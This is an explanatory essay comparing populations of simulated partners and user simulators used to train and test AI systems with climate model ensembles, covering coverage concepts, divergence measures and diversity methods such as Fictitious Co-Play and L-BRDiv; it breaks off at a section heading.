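# When a population of simulated partners adequately covers real human behavior

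## Simulated partners, climate ensembles and why they are compared

A simulated partner is a program that stands in for a person while developers train or test an AI system. People are slow, expensive and hard to schedule, so an assistant or a game-playing agent may do nearly all its practice with programs and interact with people only late in development. The simulated partners used for one purpose form a population, and developers need to know whether it covers the people the system will interact with. Climate scientists have worked on a similar question about their models since the 1990s.

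*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of the problem. A paid participant and GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, each played a customer named Daiki Johnson who contacted a shop's AI assistant to return an air purifier. GPT-4o greeted the assistant, gave its name and ZIP code in a full sentence and added that it could not remember the order number. The assistant found the order at once, and the conversation took three turns. The person typed only the same name and ZIP code. The assistant ran into an authentication error and asked again, and the person tried a user ID. When the assistant asked which order to return, the person wasn't sure. This conversation took eight turns.

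Zhou and colleagues picked this pair to illustrate a pattern, so it isn't evidence of how common the pattern is. Their totals across 165 tasks are better evidence. The assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. However, the people were participants acting out a written role, not customers who had a disappointing air purifier at home.

### Three kinds of simulated partner

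In research on cooperative games, simulated partners are usually trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program plays repeatedly and shifts its behavior toward whatever earned reward. Much of this research uses a simplified version of Overcooked, a commercial video game about cooks who share a kitchen. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built this version in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two players move around a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving area. Both players then receive 20 points. Each player has six possible actions: moving in one of four directions, standing still, and "interact", whose effect depends on the tile in front of the player.

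The rules are easy, and the difficulty comes from the five kitchens. In Cramped Room, the cooks keep bumping into each other. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a dish alone. In Counter Circuit, the cooks do better if they pass onions across the counter instead of carrying them around it, which isn't obvious.

Carroll and colleagues use a toy example to show why the partner matters so much in cooperative games. In a competitive game, an agent that plans for the worst case expects 3 points, and it gets 7 if its human opponent blunders. In a cooperative game, the agent chooses a branch worth 8 points because it assumes its partner will also choose well. If the partner blunders, both get 1. Agents trained only with copies of themselves, a method called self-play, make that assumption about every partner. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only the top one, and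 would wait there for a soup while the human filled the bottom one.

To give agents a more human partner, Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing together and kept between 12 and 17 games for each kitchen. They then trained programs to imitate the recordings by behavior cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning. The input is a description of the kitchen at one moment, in this case 64 numbers such as the distance to the nearest onion. The output is a probability for each of the six actions. Training adjusts the program to make

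$$-\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

as small as possible, where $s_t$ is the situation at time $t$, $a_t$ is what the person did in it, and $\pi$ is the probability that the program gives to that action. A simulated partner that imitates recorded human play in this way is a human proxy.

Carroll and colleagues split the recordings at random and trained one proxy to imitate the play in each part. New agents practiced with the first proxy and were tested with the second. Without the split, an agent could have scored well by learning the quirks of a single proxy. The proxies were still crude. Some walked into each other indefinitely, so the researchers made any proxy stuck in one position for three steps take a random action. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the proxies scored well below an average person. They also never learned during a game, whereas the researchers reported that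 people in a later trial figured out the agents' habits and adapted to them.

Other researchers dropped human data from training altogether. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained 32 agents separately in self-play and saved each at three stages: untrained, halfway to its final score, and finished. They then trained one more agent as a best response to this collection, which means it learned to do as well as possible with those partners. The aim was zero-shot coordination, or working well with a new partner without practicing together first. The team still used a human proxy in testing, as one of several convenient partners that helped them decide which agents to test with people. Researchers have continued to test with human proxies. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025), for example, reports how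 well its agents coordinate with one.

Conversation needs a different sort of partner. A user simulator is a language model that plays the human side of a conversation with an AI assistant. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation*, reduce its job to drawing the next message from a probability distribution,

$$P(u_t \mid C_{t-1}, \Psi)$$

where $u_t$ is the user's message at turn $t$, $C_{t-1}$ is the conversation so far, and $\Psi$ is whatever background on the user the developer supplies. Some developers retrain a model on human dialogues for this purpose. It is much easier to write a prompt for a general-purpose model, and that ease is a large part of why user simulators have spread.

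The air purifier task comes from τ-bench, a test with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The simulator receives written instructions about what the customer wants. The assistant has a database and a set of company policies, and an automatic check compares the final state of the database with the correct one. Zhou and colleagues point out that some simulators in such tests also rate the assistant afterwards, as a customer would. In training, user simulators mostly produce conversations in bulk, so that developers can train assistants on them without paying human annotators to write the dialogues.

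A persona is a written description of an invented person that a language model is told to act out. In Ni and colleagues' notation, a persona fills $\Psi$ with a list of attributes, such as age, interests or manner of speaking. Without a persona, $\Psi$ takes a default value and the simulator is meant to represent an average user. Personas let a developer get many simulated partners from one model, nominally a different customer for each description.

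Personas add variety to training data. BASES, a system in the survey, generates diverse user profiles and simulates their web searches on a large scale, because real search records are scarce and private. In evaluation, personas let testers change the customer while holding everything else fixed. Zhou and colleagues tried this on 50 tasks, with mixed results. In the persona prompt, they told the simulator to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and get frustrated after errors.

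### What a climate ensemble is

Near the end of their 2019 paper, Carroll and colleagues suggest training agents with many human models at once. They write that those models could even be inaccurate, as long as "in aggregate they cover the range of possible human behavior". The set of simulated partners then has to cover human behavior, rather than any single partner, and climate scientists have long worked with sets of imperfect models.

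A climate model is a program that simulates the physics, chemistry and biology of the atmosphere, land and oceans, as Carbon Brief's *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science* explains. It divides the planet into a grid and uses approximate formulas for anything smaller than a grid cell, such as an ocean eddy. *The use of the multi-model ensemble in probabilistic climate projections* (Tebaldi and Knutti, 2007) acknowledges that modelers often choose the values in those formulas because they "seem to work". Different groups choose different values. Most of their models match the present climate reasonably well but diverge substantially over the twenty-first century, even when they start from the same assumptions about greenhouse gases.

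An ensemble is a set of models or model runs that scientists use together to estimate the same thing. *Challenges in combining projections from multiple climate models* (Knutti, Furrer and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes two kinds. A perturbed physics ensemble consists of runs of one model with different internal settings. A multi-model ensemble consists of structurally different models from different groups.

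The best-known multi-model ensembles come from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), an international effort that develops common experiments and helps distribute the output (Dunne et al., 2025, *An evolving CMIP7 and Fast Track in support of future climate assessment*). In one early experiment, carbon dioxide rose by 1% a year. Each modeling group runs the experiments on its own model and sends the results, in a standard format, to a shared archive. The project's third phase, which contributed to the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, included 23 models from 16 institutions. The seventh is under way, and Carbon Brief reports that more than 30 modeling centers should contribute.

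Climate scientists call such a collection an "ensemble of opportunity" because, as Tebaldi and Knutti explain, the organizers ask for results from anyone willing to contribute. Who contributes depends on interest, funding and computing time, so the collection is neither a random nor a systematic sample. The next collection could give a different answer even if nobody had learned anything new about the climate.

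In the third phase, estimates of warming by 2100 seemed to vary more for two lower-emissions scenarios than for the high-emissions one, the reverse of what one would expect. Knutti and colleagues found that this was because fewer groups had run the high-emissions scenario. When they kept only the models that had run all the scenarios, the range of estimates for the two lower-emissions scenarios shrank sharply.

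A less obvious bias is that most groups submit only their best model, and there is no reason to expect a set of best guesses to cover the full range of what is possible. Climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, ranged from about 2.0 to 4.5°C across the models that Tebaldi and Knutti reviewed. Studies with simpler models and perturbed settings found a substantial chance that it is above 4.5°C, perhaps 6°C or higher, but no model in the multi-model collections came close to 6°C.

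Scientists use these collections anyway, and Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019), in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, describe two hopes behind the practice. The first is that agreement between models implies robustness, so a result that appears in nearly all of them doesn't depend on the peculiarities of any one. The second, more ambitious hope is that the spread, meaning how much the members differ on some measure, approximates probability. Tebaldi and Knutti describe an early case from 2001, in which two researchers calculated the fraction of 17 models that warmed by more than a given amount and treated it as the probability of that much warming.

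Both hopes depend on the models being independent in some useful sense. In *Model Independence Day*, Gavin Schmidt (2018) describes two ways that agreement between models can mislead. Two models may be nearly the same, so their agreement adds no information. Or they may have been developed separately but share a false assumption about the world, which leads them to the same error.

### The comparison

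Work on simulated partners has seldom borrowed explicitly from this literature. Ni and colleagues mention climate simulation only to contrast it with human behavior, which they describe as less deterministic. The pairs below are therefore analogies, and each needs to be justified separately.

| Climate science | Simulated people |
|---|---|
| Climate model | Simulated partner |
| Code that several models share | Base language model that several simulators or personas share |
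| Observations of past and present climate | Data from held-out people, who played no part in building or tuning the population |
| Future climate | Results with people the system has not yet met |

The likeness is closest in the second row. Tebaldi and Knutti mention groups that entered one model at two resolutions, or one ocean model coupled to two different atmosphere models. Of the 31 user simulators that Zhou and colleagues compared, 18 belong to the model families of three companies. Another, HumanLike-7B, is a retrained version of Qwen2.5-7B, which is also in the set. Personas run on one language model have even more in common and resemble a perturbed physics ensemble, where a flaw in the core model can appear in every member.

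The 31 simulators are also an ensemble of opportunity, since they are models that happened to exist and nobody chose them to represent kinds of customers. Strouse and colleagues assembled their 32 agents more deliberately, but those agents vary in random starting values and amount of training, and relating these differences to the ways people vary requires an argument.

Tebaldi and Knutti warn that a climate model can match the observed record simply because its builders tuned it to that record. Simulated partners carry the same risk. Carroll and colleagues guard against it by splitting their recordings, and Zhou and colleagues do so by keeping their human conversations out of simulator training.

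In the last row, people who test AI systems have the easier job, because they can recruit new people as soon as next week to check their simulated partners against. Climate scientists cannot yet check a projection for 2100, and Tebaldi and Knutti doubt that even waiting a century would settle whether it was right, because actual emissions will not follow the assumed scenario in detail.

It is harder to say which people to recruit. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria worked through τ-bench retail tasks with the same assistant. Within the United States, the assistant succeeded on 50.6% of tasks with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Climate scientists have one Earth to observe, and every model in their ensembles is meant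 to reproduce it. A simulated population has to match a whole distribution of people, so its members should differ from one another even if each perfectly matched a real person.

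## What it means to cover human behavior

A population of simulated partners can cover human behavior in at least three senses, and it can succeed in one while failing in another.

Support coverage means that every kind of behavior people show appears somewhere in the population, however rarely. ("Support" is the statistical term for all outcomes with some probability of happening.) Density matching also requires each kind to appear as often as it does among people. Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Generators*, treat the two as competing aims.

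A simulated population has best-response coverage if, for every real person, it includes a partner for whom the AI system's best response is the same. If a shop's AI assistant should handle a chatty customer and a terse one identically, the population needs only one of them. The term isn't standard. It adapts an idea from Rahman, Cui and Stone's *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023), which defines coverage over all possible partners instead of real people.

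### An invented example

Suppose that customers come in four types, and that a developer tests an assistant on two simulated populations. All the numbers are invented.

| Type | Share of people | Assistant's success rate | Share of near-match population | Share of even population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 90% | 62% | 25% |
| B | 30% | 80% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 8% | 70% | 8% | 25% |
| D | 2% | 0% | 0% | 25% |

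The assistant's average success rate with real people is 0.60 × 90% + 0.30 × 80% + 0.08 × 70% + 0.02 × 0% = 83.6%. Testing with the near-match population gives a close estimate, 85.4%, but never shows that the assistant fails every customer of type D. Testing with the even population shows this within a few conversations, but gives an average of 60%, almost 24 points too low.

Precision and recall put part of this difference into numbers. Precision is the share of the population's behavior that some real person also shows. Recall is the share of human behavior that the population contains. If $P(x)$ is how often behavior $x$ occurs among people and $Q(x)$ is how often it occurs in the population, then

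$$\text{precision} = \sum_{x:\,P(x)>0} Q(x), \qquad \text{recall} = \sum_{x:\,Q(x)>0} P(x)$$

Both populations have a precision of 100%. The even population also has a recall of 100%, although its proportions are badly wrong. The near-match population has a recall of 98%, but the 2% it misses is the only group that the assistant always fails.

Divergences compare the proportions as well. The forward Kullback–Leibler divergence takes each behavior that people show, measures on a logarithmic scale how much rarer it is in the population, and averages the results by how common the behavior is among people:

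$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

If the population lacks something that people do, $Q(x)$ is zero and the divergence is infinite. The backward divergence swaps the roles:

$$D(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_x Q(x)\ln\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

It becomes infinite when the population contains behavior that no person shows, and it is lenient about omissions. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their midpoint, $M = (P+Q)/2$:

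$$JS(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D(Q\,\|\,M)$$

It treats the two sides alike and never exceeds $\ln 2$, about 0.69. For the invented customers, the values are:

| | Near-match population | Even population |
|---|---|---|
| Forward Kullback–Leibler | infinite | 0.44 |
| Backward Kullback–Leibler | 0.02 | 0.65 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.007 | 0.12 |

So a developer who looks only at the Jensen–Shannon divergence will pick the near-match population, while one who looks only at the forward divergence will reject it. The forward divergence is also sensitive to sample size. A type may be missing only because the sample was small, so analysts usually smooth the counts first, and the result then depends on how much they smooth.

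### Which meaning suits which purpose

A developer needs density matching to estimate an average. The near-match population's estimate is off by less than two points despite its gap, because type D is rare.

To find rare failures, a developer needs support coverage, and even a perfect density match is a slow way to get it. If type D customers make up 2% of a population, a developer must randomly draw 149 conversations to have a 95% chance of meeting at least one, compared with 11 conversations if they make up 25%.

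Comparing two assistants is harder. Suppose a second assistant succeeds with the four types 84%, 78%, 70% and 60% of the time (also invented). It averages 80.6% with people, so the first assistant wins by three points. The first also wins with the near-match population, but the second wins with the even population, 73% to 60%. If one assistant did better with every type, it would win whatever the proportions, so it makes sense to compare type by type first. When the winner changes from type to type, the developer needs the human proportions, or a reason to care about something other than the average.

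In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) trained agents to play three rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The partners were nine fixed programs. An agent trained on an equal mix of them had the best average score, 8.54 points, but scored only 2.00 with its worst partner. An agent trained for the worst case scored at least 3.00 with every partner and averaged 7.69. Which agent is better depends on whether a very bad outcome with one partner is tolerable. The agent trained for the worst case had also practiced against so much defection that it hadn't learned what to do with a partner who cooperated.

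Training a robust partner requires best-response coverage, since an agent can't learn a response that no training partner rewards. Proportions matter less if the agent can work out what kind of partner it has. In *ROTATE*, Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025) describe a task where it can't. Two players each grab one of two objects at the same moment, and they succeed only if they grab different ones. No agent can do well with both a partner who always takes the first object and a partner who always takes the second. If 90% of people take the first, the agent should take the second, but a developer would know that only from the human proportions. In a longer task, the agent could observe its partner briefly and adapt.

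Villin and colleagues also prove a result that ties support coverage to the worst case. Suppose that every real partner is within a distance $\varepsilon$ of some training partner, where distance is the largest total difference between their action probabilities in any situation. Then an agent's score with a real partner differs from its score with the nearby training partner by less than

$$\frac{\varepsilon T^2 r}{2}$$

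where $T$ is the number of steps and $r$ is the largest possible reward per step. An agent trained for the worst case therefore keeps most of its guarantee when it meets real partners. As Villin and colleagues point out, nothing similar holds for the average, because all the real partners might resemble the worst training partner. The bound is also very loose. In a game of 100 steps worth at most one point each, with an $\varepsilon$ of just 0.01, it allows a difference of 50 points out of 100.

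### The case for support coverage

Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that density matching is the wrong aim for stress tests. In many such tests, the critical failures come from rare users with extreme behavior, who barely affect an average. They also complain that when a developer simply asks a language model for diverse personas, the results cluster around agreeable stereotypes.

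Their method searches for a persona-writing program that developers can reuse in any setting. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, first turned short descriptions into 50 questionnaires, on subjects ranging from elderly villagers in rural Japan to the shades of the Greek underworld. Each questionnaire usually measured two or three traits. A candidate program then wrote 25 personas per questionnaire in two stages. It first chose each persona's position on the traits, one persona after another, and then filled in the details of each separately. A smaller model answered the questions as each persona. The answers gave each persona a position on every trait, and six geometric measures scored how well the whole set filled the space of possible trait positions. AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to rewrite code, altered the program over 500 rounds and kept the versions that scored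 well. The team held back ten questionnaires for a final test.

This search used no human answers, so the personas might not have resembled real people. To check, Paglieri and colleagues compared 100 personas from each of five methods with 1,000 real responses to the Big Five Inventory, a questionnaire about five broad personality traits. Their measures included the share of personas that fell within the range of the human answers, which acts as precision, and the share of the human distribution that had a persona close by, which acts as recall.

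| Method | Within human range | Human distribution covered | Kullback–Leibler divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved persona generator | 98.0% | 62.9% | 0.99 |
| Starting program rewritten by Claude Opus 4.6 to increase diversity | 100% | 54.1% | 2.16 |
| Nemotron Personas, based on US demographic statistics | 100% | 51.5% | 3.00 |
| Personas built from invented childhood and early adult memories | 100% | 44.0% | 3.73 |
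| A name and nothing else | 100% | 28.1% | 5.03 |

Held-out people, scored the same way, covered 91.1%, so that is a fairer ceiling than 100%. Precision alone doesn't measure coverage. The personas in the bottom row, which have only a name, can score well on precision because they all sit near the middle, where there are plenty of real people.

The evolved generator scored best on density as well as coverage, and Paglieri and colleagues conclude that the two aims don't conflict. That goes a little far, because Nemotron Personas matches people on demographics and nobody tuned it to match their personalities, so beating it doesn't show that aiming for the right density fails. The human answers also came from an online collection of personality tests, whose users aren't a random sample of any population. And although the search never used those answers, the Big Five Inventory was one of four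 examples that Gemini received when it wrote the training questionnaires. The result does show that ordinary personas cluster so severely that spreading them out improves density too.

Paglieri and colleagues then tried the personas on two imaginary products. One was a food app that charged $140 a week for a meal plan with fixed delivery times. The evolved personas raised 76.9% of the known problems, against 70.5% for Nemotron Personas and 15.7% for the personas with only a name. They brought up problems such as shared fridges and older people needing to order by landline. However, the "known problems" were the complaints that simulated personas had raised under any of the methods, so they couldn't include a problem that only real people would think of.

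### Resampling and the case for density matching

Paglieri and colleagues also argue that support should come first because a developer can resample a population that covers the full support to match any target density. The invented example supports this argument, since resampling the even population works perfectly. If each A is counted 2.4 times, each B 1.2 times, each C 0.32 times and each D 0.08 times, the average is 83.6%. (Statisticians call these numbers importance weights.) The near-match population cannot be corrected this way, because no weight turns zero customers of type D into 2%.

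"Full support" is hard to achieve, though. The evolved generator covered 62.9% of the human distribution on five traits, and resampling can't supply the rest. Paglieri and colleagues acknowledge that a finite population can't exactly cover a continuous range. Full support also gets harder quickly as traits are added. Ten yes-or-no traits have 1,024 combinations, so 100 personas leave more than 900 of them uncovered.

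The developer must also know the target density, which requires data about real people. Demographic shares are easy to look up, but nobody publishes the share of customers who lose their order number and then get annoyed. Finally, resampling changes how many simulated customers of each type there are, but not how they behave. If the simulated type D customers are more patient than the real ones, the weighted average will be wrong even if the weights are correct.

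These limits are a large part of the reason to get the density right from the start. *MetaPersona* (2026) argues that if personas misrepresent the makeup of the target population, careful prompting later can't correct the problem. The concern extends to how traits combine. A population could have the right shares of elderly customers and impatient customers but the wrong share of customers who are both.

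*Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025) compared the language model Qwen2.5-72B's answers to a personality questionnaire with those of one million people from 223 countries and regions. Existing sets of personas brought the model's answers closer to the human distribution than using no persona, but a substantial gap remained. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) identifies one cause of this mismatch, which is that when a model plays each person independently, the simulated people's answers cluster around the model's default. It proposes modeling the distribution of answers first and then assigning those answers to characters.

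That remedy resembles Paglieri and colleagues' method despite their rival aims, since the first stage of their generator also sets each simulated person's position before filling in any details. Both methods set the composition of the population as a whole, but they aim for different compositions, and the right one depends on the purpose. A developer who has found a failure will usually want to know how many people it affects before deciding what to fix first, so the density matters even in a stress test.

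### Minimum coverage sets

Rahman and colleagues study ad hoc teamwork, which has much the same goal as zero-shot coordination. They ask which partners an agent should train with when its future partners are unknown.

Start with every possible partner, where a partner is a complete rule for what to do in every situation. For each partner, find a best response. Any set of responses that includes at least one best response to every partner is a coverage set. In symbols, if $R(\pi, q)$ is the expected score when an agent following response $\pi$ plays with partner $q$, a set $C$ is a coverage set when

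$$\text{for every } q \text{ there is some } \pi^* \in C \text{ with } R(\pi^*, q) = \max_\pi R(\pi, q)$$

A minimum coverage set contains a best response to every partner, and removing any one response would leave some partner without one. The set consists of ways for the agent to act, so building the training population takes one more step, which is to choose, for each response in the set, a partner to whom it is the best response.

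For example, in one of their test games, two players walk to the corners of a grid, labeled A to D. They score 10 if both reach A or both reach B, and 8 if both reach C or both reach D. They score 6 if one reaches A or B and the other reaches C or D, and nothing if one reaches A and the other B, or one reaches C and the other D. The best response is always to go to the same corner as the partner, so the minimum coverage set has four responses, and four training partners are enough.

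In a realistic task nobody can list all possible partners, so Rahman and colleagues estimate part of the set with an algorithm called L-BRDiv. It trains $K$ partners together with $K$ intended responses. The aim is to make each matched pair score as high as possible,

$$\max \sum_{i=1}^{K} R(\pi_i, q_i)$$

subject to two conditions for every $i \neq j$:

$$R(\pi_j, q_i) + \tau \le R(\pi_i, q_i), \qquad R(\pi_i, q_j) + \tau \le R(\pi_i, q_i)$$

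The first condition requires partner $i$ to do better with its own response than with any other partner's response. The second requires response $i$ to do better with its own partner than with any other. The small margin $\tau$ rules out duplicates. Each condition has its own penalty weight, which rises during training while the policies violate the condition and falls back toward zero once they satisfy it.

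Earlier methods, such as LIPO, rewarded high scores in matched pairs and subtracted the scores in mismatched pairs, multiplied by a single fixed weight, $\alpha$. In the corner game, this ranks a wrong population above the correct one for every possible $\alpha$. The correct four partners earn $36 - 48\alpha$, while a population with two partners who go to A and two who go to B earns $40 - 40\alpha$, although nobody in it ever goes to C or D. L-BRDiv's conditions exclude that population because the two A partners are interchangeable.

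L-BRDiv found all four corner responses, and agents trained on its partners clearly beat those trained on partners from the earlier methods in three of four games. In a food-collecting game with six possible orders for picking up three objects, it found five of the orders in three runs and four in the fourth. But the test partners were simple hand-written programs, not people. The researchers also set $K$ to the true size of each game's minimum coverage set, which the developer of a shop's assistant could not know.

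The same idea helps with choosing partners for a test. In *ZSC-Eval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) train many candidate partners for games such as Overcooked. Each candidate receives the normal reward plus a bonus or penalty for particular events, so that it develops its own habits. A teammate with the normal reward then learns a best response to it. The researchers count the events in each best response and choose the partners whose best responses differ most from one another. They call this difference best-response diversity. When they instead chose partners whose own behavior differed most, the best responses were less varied, because partners that behave differently often call for similar play. An agent that happened to know the one response such partners share would score misleadingly well on a test full of them.

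### Possible partners and human partners

A minimum coverage set covers every possible partner, and people make up a tiny part of that space. For example, one possible partner is a cook who serves soup only after the other player has walked around the counter three times. That cook may require a separate best response, but an agent that will play with people wastes practice by preparing for it.

A complete set, with a best response to every possible partner, includes one for every person. It may be much smaller than the space of partners it covers, since many odd partners share a best response with ordinary ones. But L-BRDiv finds only $K$ responses. If the complete set contains thousands, nothing ensures that those $K$ are the ones needed to work with people.

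Developers can also restrict which partners count. Wang, Rahman and colleagues admit only competent partners, meaning those with whom some teammate could reach a minimum score. They then generate partners with high regret, which is the gap between the best possible teammate's score with a partner and the current agent's score. In the invented example, type D is worth including only if a better assistant could help those customers. Training this way gave the highest scores on five of six tasks, again with programs as test partners. On the Counter Circuit kitchen in Overcooked, a moderate emphasis on competence worked better than a strong one, so training with the most cooperative partners didn't work best.

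Competent partners don't necessarily behave like humans. ROTATE, the training method, penalizes partners who become impossible to work with partway through, such as a robot cook that shuts down for good whenever someone comes too close. Wang, Rahman and colleagues reason that partners acting in good faith won't do this. Yet a customer who leaves after the assistant's first mistake does much the same thing, and such customers are common enough. In 2023, Rahman, Cui and Stone, who also co-wrote *ROTATE*, had chosen to keep self-sabotaging partners because real teammates might behave that way. For an agent that will deal with the public, their earlier choice seems safer, at least until someone has checked how often real customers leave.

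## How diversity within a population is measured

Developers can compute how much simulated partners differ from one another without recruiting people, which helps explain why diversity scores are common in work on both games and personas. They hope that a varied enough population will include a close match for any real partner. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, argue that the more diverse a population is, the more likely it is to cover most human behavior. But a score that only compares members of the population with one another can't confirm this, and every common score can rise without the population becoming any closer to human behavior.

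### Distances between members

The simplest scores treat each member as a point. A persona's coordinates might be its questionnaire results on each trait, as they were for Paglieri and colleagues. If $n$ members sit at points $z_1, \dots, z_n$ and $d$ is the distance between two points, then

$$\text{average distance} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(z_i, z_j), \qquad \text{minimum distance} = \min_{i\neq j} d(z_i, z_j)$$

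The convex hull volume is the volume of the smallest convex shape that contains every point. With two traits, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. The largest empty region is the biggest gap, which is the distance from the loneliest spot $x$ in the trait space to the nearest member:

$$\text{largest empty region} = \max_x \min_i d(x, z_i)$$

To estimate coverage, a developer can draw random spots in the trait space and count how many have a member nearby.

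These scores can disagree badly. Suppose two populations each have 100 personas that vary only in patience, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one population, half the personas are at 0 and half are at 1, while in the other they are evenly spaced along the scale.

| | Half at each end | Evenly spaced |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Minimum distance | 0 | 0.01 |
| Convex hull (here, a length) | 1 | 1 |
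| Largest empty region | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Share of the scale within 0.05 of a persona | 10% | 100% |

The first population has the higher average distance, although it amounts to two customers copied 50 times each. The convex hull is the same for both. The minimum distance ranks them correctly, but a single duplicate among 100 otherwise excellent personas would also reduce it to zero. Paglieri and colleagues combined six scores so that a population couldn't do well by exploiting one of them, and they describe the scores as proxies for psychological coverage.

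Even the last two rows of the table describe the trait space rather than real people. A population can cover every combination of patience and talkativeness and still include no one who pastes in the wrong order number, because its designers didn't make that error a dimension of the trait space.

A similar problem arises when a developer selects a few personas from a large pool. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) counts a persona as covered if a selected persona lies within a radius $r$ of it, and gives an exact method for choosing the set by this criterion. It also gives an exact method for maximizing the smallest distance between selected personas, a problem that is computationally hard in general. However, both methods are exact only relative to the pool. Full coverage means that the selected personas represent the rest of the pool, so if the whole pool is too polite, the selection will be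 too.

### Fictitious Co-Play

In 2021, Strouse and colleagues built an influential early population of partners for cooperative games without using a diversity score. They trained 32 agents and saved each one at three stages. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, relies on two kinds of variation. Agents that start from different random values can settle on different habits, such as which side to pass on when two cooks meet. Agents saved early in training stand in for less skilled players. These partners stayed fixed while the final agent trained with them, so only the final agent adapted.

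When paired with a human proxy, the full method delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game across five kitchens, compared with 4.7 when the early versions were left out. Adding partners with different network designs raised the average to 7.0 when the early versions were missing, but did not help the full method (9.9).

The researchers then recruited 114 people online. Each played 20 one-minute games with a random sequence of agents and kitchens, and after every two games said which partner they preferred. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered the most soups on average, and players preferred it to every alternative, including an agent trained with an imitation of human play. It also divided its cooking between two pots about as evenly as people did, whereas the other agents used one pot much more than the other.

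The phrase "without human data" in the paper's title is accurate for training, but not for the human proxy that helped the team choose which agents to test with people. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that someone had to train and select the partners by hand, and that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large population. They suggest rewarding diversity directly as one way around this.

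### Entropy and random behavior

Zhao and colleagues do so with population entropy. In each situation $s$, they average the members' action probabilities and compute how unpredictable the average is:

$$\bar\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i(a \mid s), \qquad PE(s) = -\sum_a \bar\pi(a \mid s)\ln\bar\pi(a \mid s)$$

During training, each agent receives the game's reward plus a bonus of $-\alpha \ln \bar\pi(a \mid s)$, where $\alpha$ sets the bonus's weight. The bonus is larger for actions that are rarer in the population. Zhao and colleagues first considered a fuller measure, which adds the members' average entropy to the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between every pair. That measure requires comparing all pairs and can become infinite. They maximize population entropy instead, which avoids both problems and which they prove never exceeds the fuller measure.

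But acting at random also raises entropy. Overcooked has six actions, so the highest possible entropy is $\ln 6$, about 1.792. In Counter Circuit, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.04 increased the population's entropy from 0.988 to 1.791. Averaged across its members, the population was then almost equally likely to take any action. The default population had five agents, and five perfectly predictable agents could reach at most $\ln 5$, about 1.609, so at least some of that entropy came from randomness in individual agents' behavior. In the team's video, one of the more diverse agents drops an onion in an arbitrary place.

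Some randomness may be useful. Strouse and colleagues' untrained partners also acted more or less at random, and the early versions as a group more than doubled the score with the human proxy. In games with workers recruited online, Zhao and colleagues' agent scored higher on average than agents from self-play, Fictitious Co-Play and other methods, and about as well as pairs of people. Its training also chose difficult partners more often, and removing either this preference or the entropy bonus lowered scores with a human proxy. The bonus evidently helped, but that doesn't mean the population covered people. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee for human partners, like Villin and colleagues' bound, requires some member of the population to behave almost exactly like the person, and high entropy doesn't establish that any member does.

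Subtracting each member's own randomness removes the incentive to add noise. The result is the Jensen–Shannon divergence for a whole population:

$$JS(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n) = H(\bar\pi) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(\pi_i)$$

where $H$ is entropy. Suppose two cooks reach a fork. If both toss a coin, the population entropy is 0.69 and the divergence is 0. If one always goes left and the other always goes right, both scores are 0.69.

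### Different routes to the same plan

Trajectory Diversity, or TrajeDi, another method from 2021, applies this divergence to trajectories, which are complete records of a game's situations and actions. As *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026) sets out the objective, training maximizes

$$J(BR) + \alpha\, JS(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n) + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[J_{XP}(BR, \pi_i) + J(\pi_i)\right]$$

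Here $J(\pi_i)$ is partner $i$'s score when paired with a copy of itself, $BR$ is the agent learning a best response to the whole population, and $J_{XP}(BR, \pi_i)$ is the score of $BR$ and partner $i$ together. The population trains at the same time as $BR$, which will later be paired with unfamiliar partners.

Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, object that statistical divergences of this kind ignore the task. A cook can take many routes to the same pot, and the divergence counts them all as different. For example, a cook who crosses an open floor, four squares to the right and four down, has 70 shortest routes. If each of 70 agents always takes a different one, the divergence between their trajectories is $\ln 70$, the maximum for 70 agents, even though they all bring an onion to the same pot. Practice with these agents would teach another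 cook to stay out of the way, which is useful in a cramped kitchen, but not what to do with a partner who never fetches onions.

### Partners that sabotage strangers

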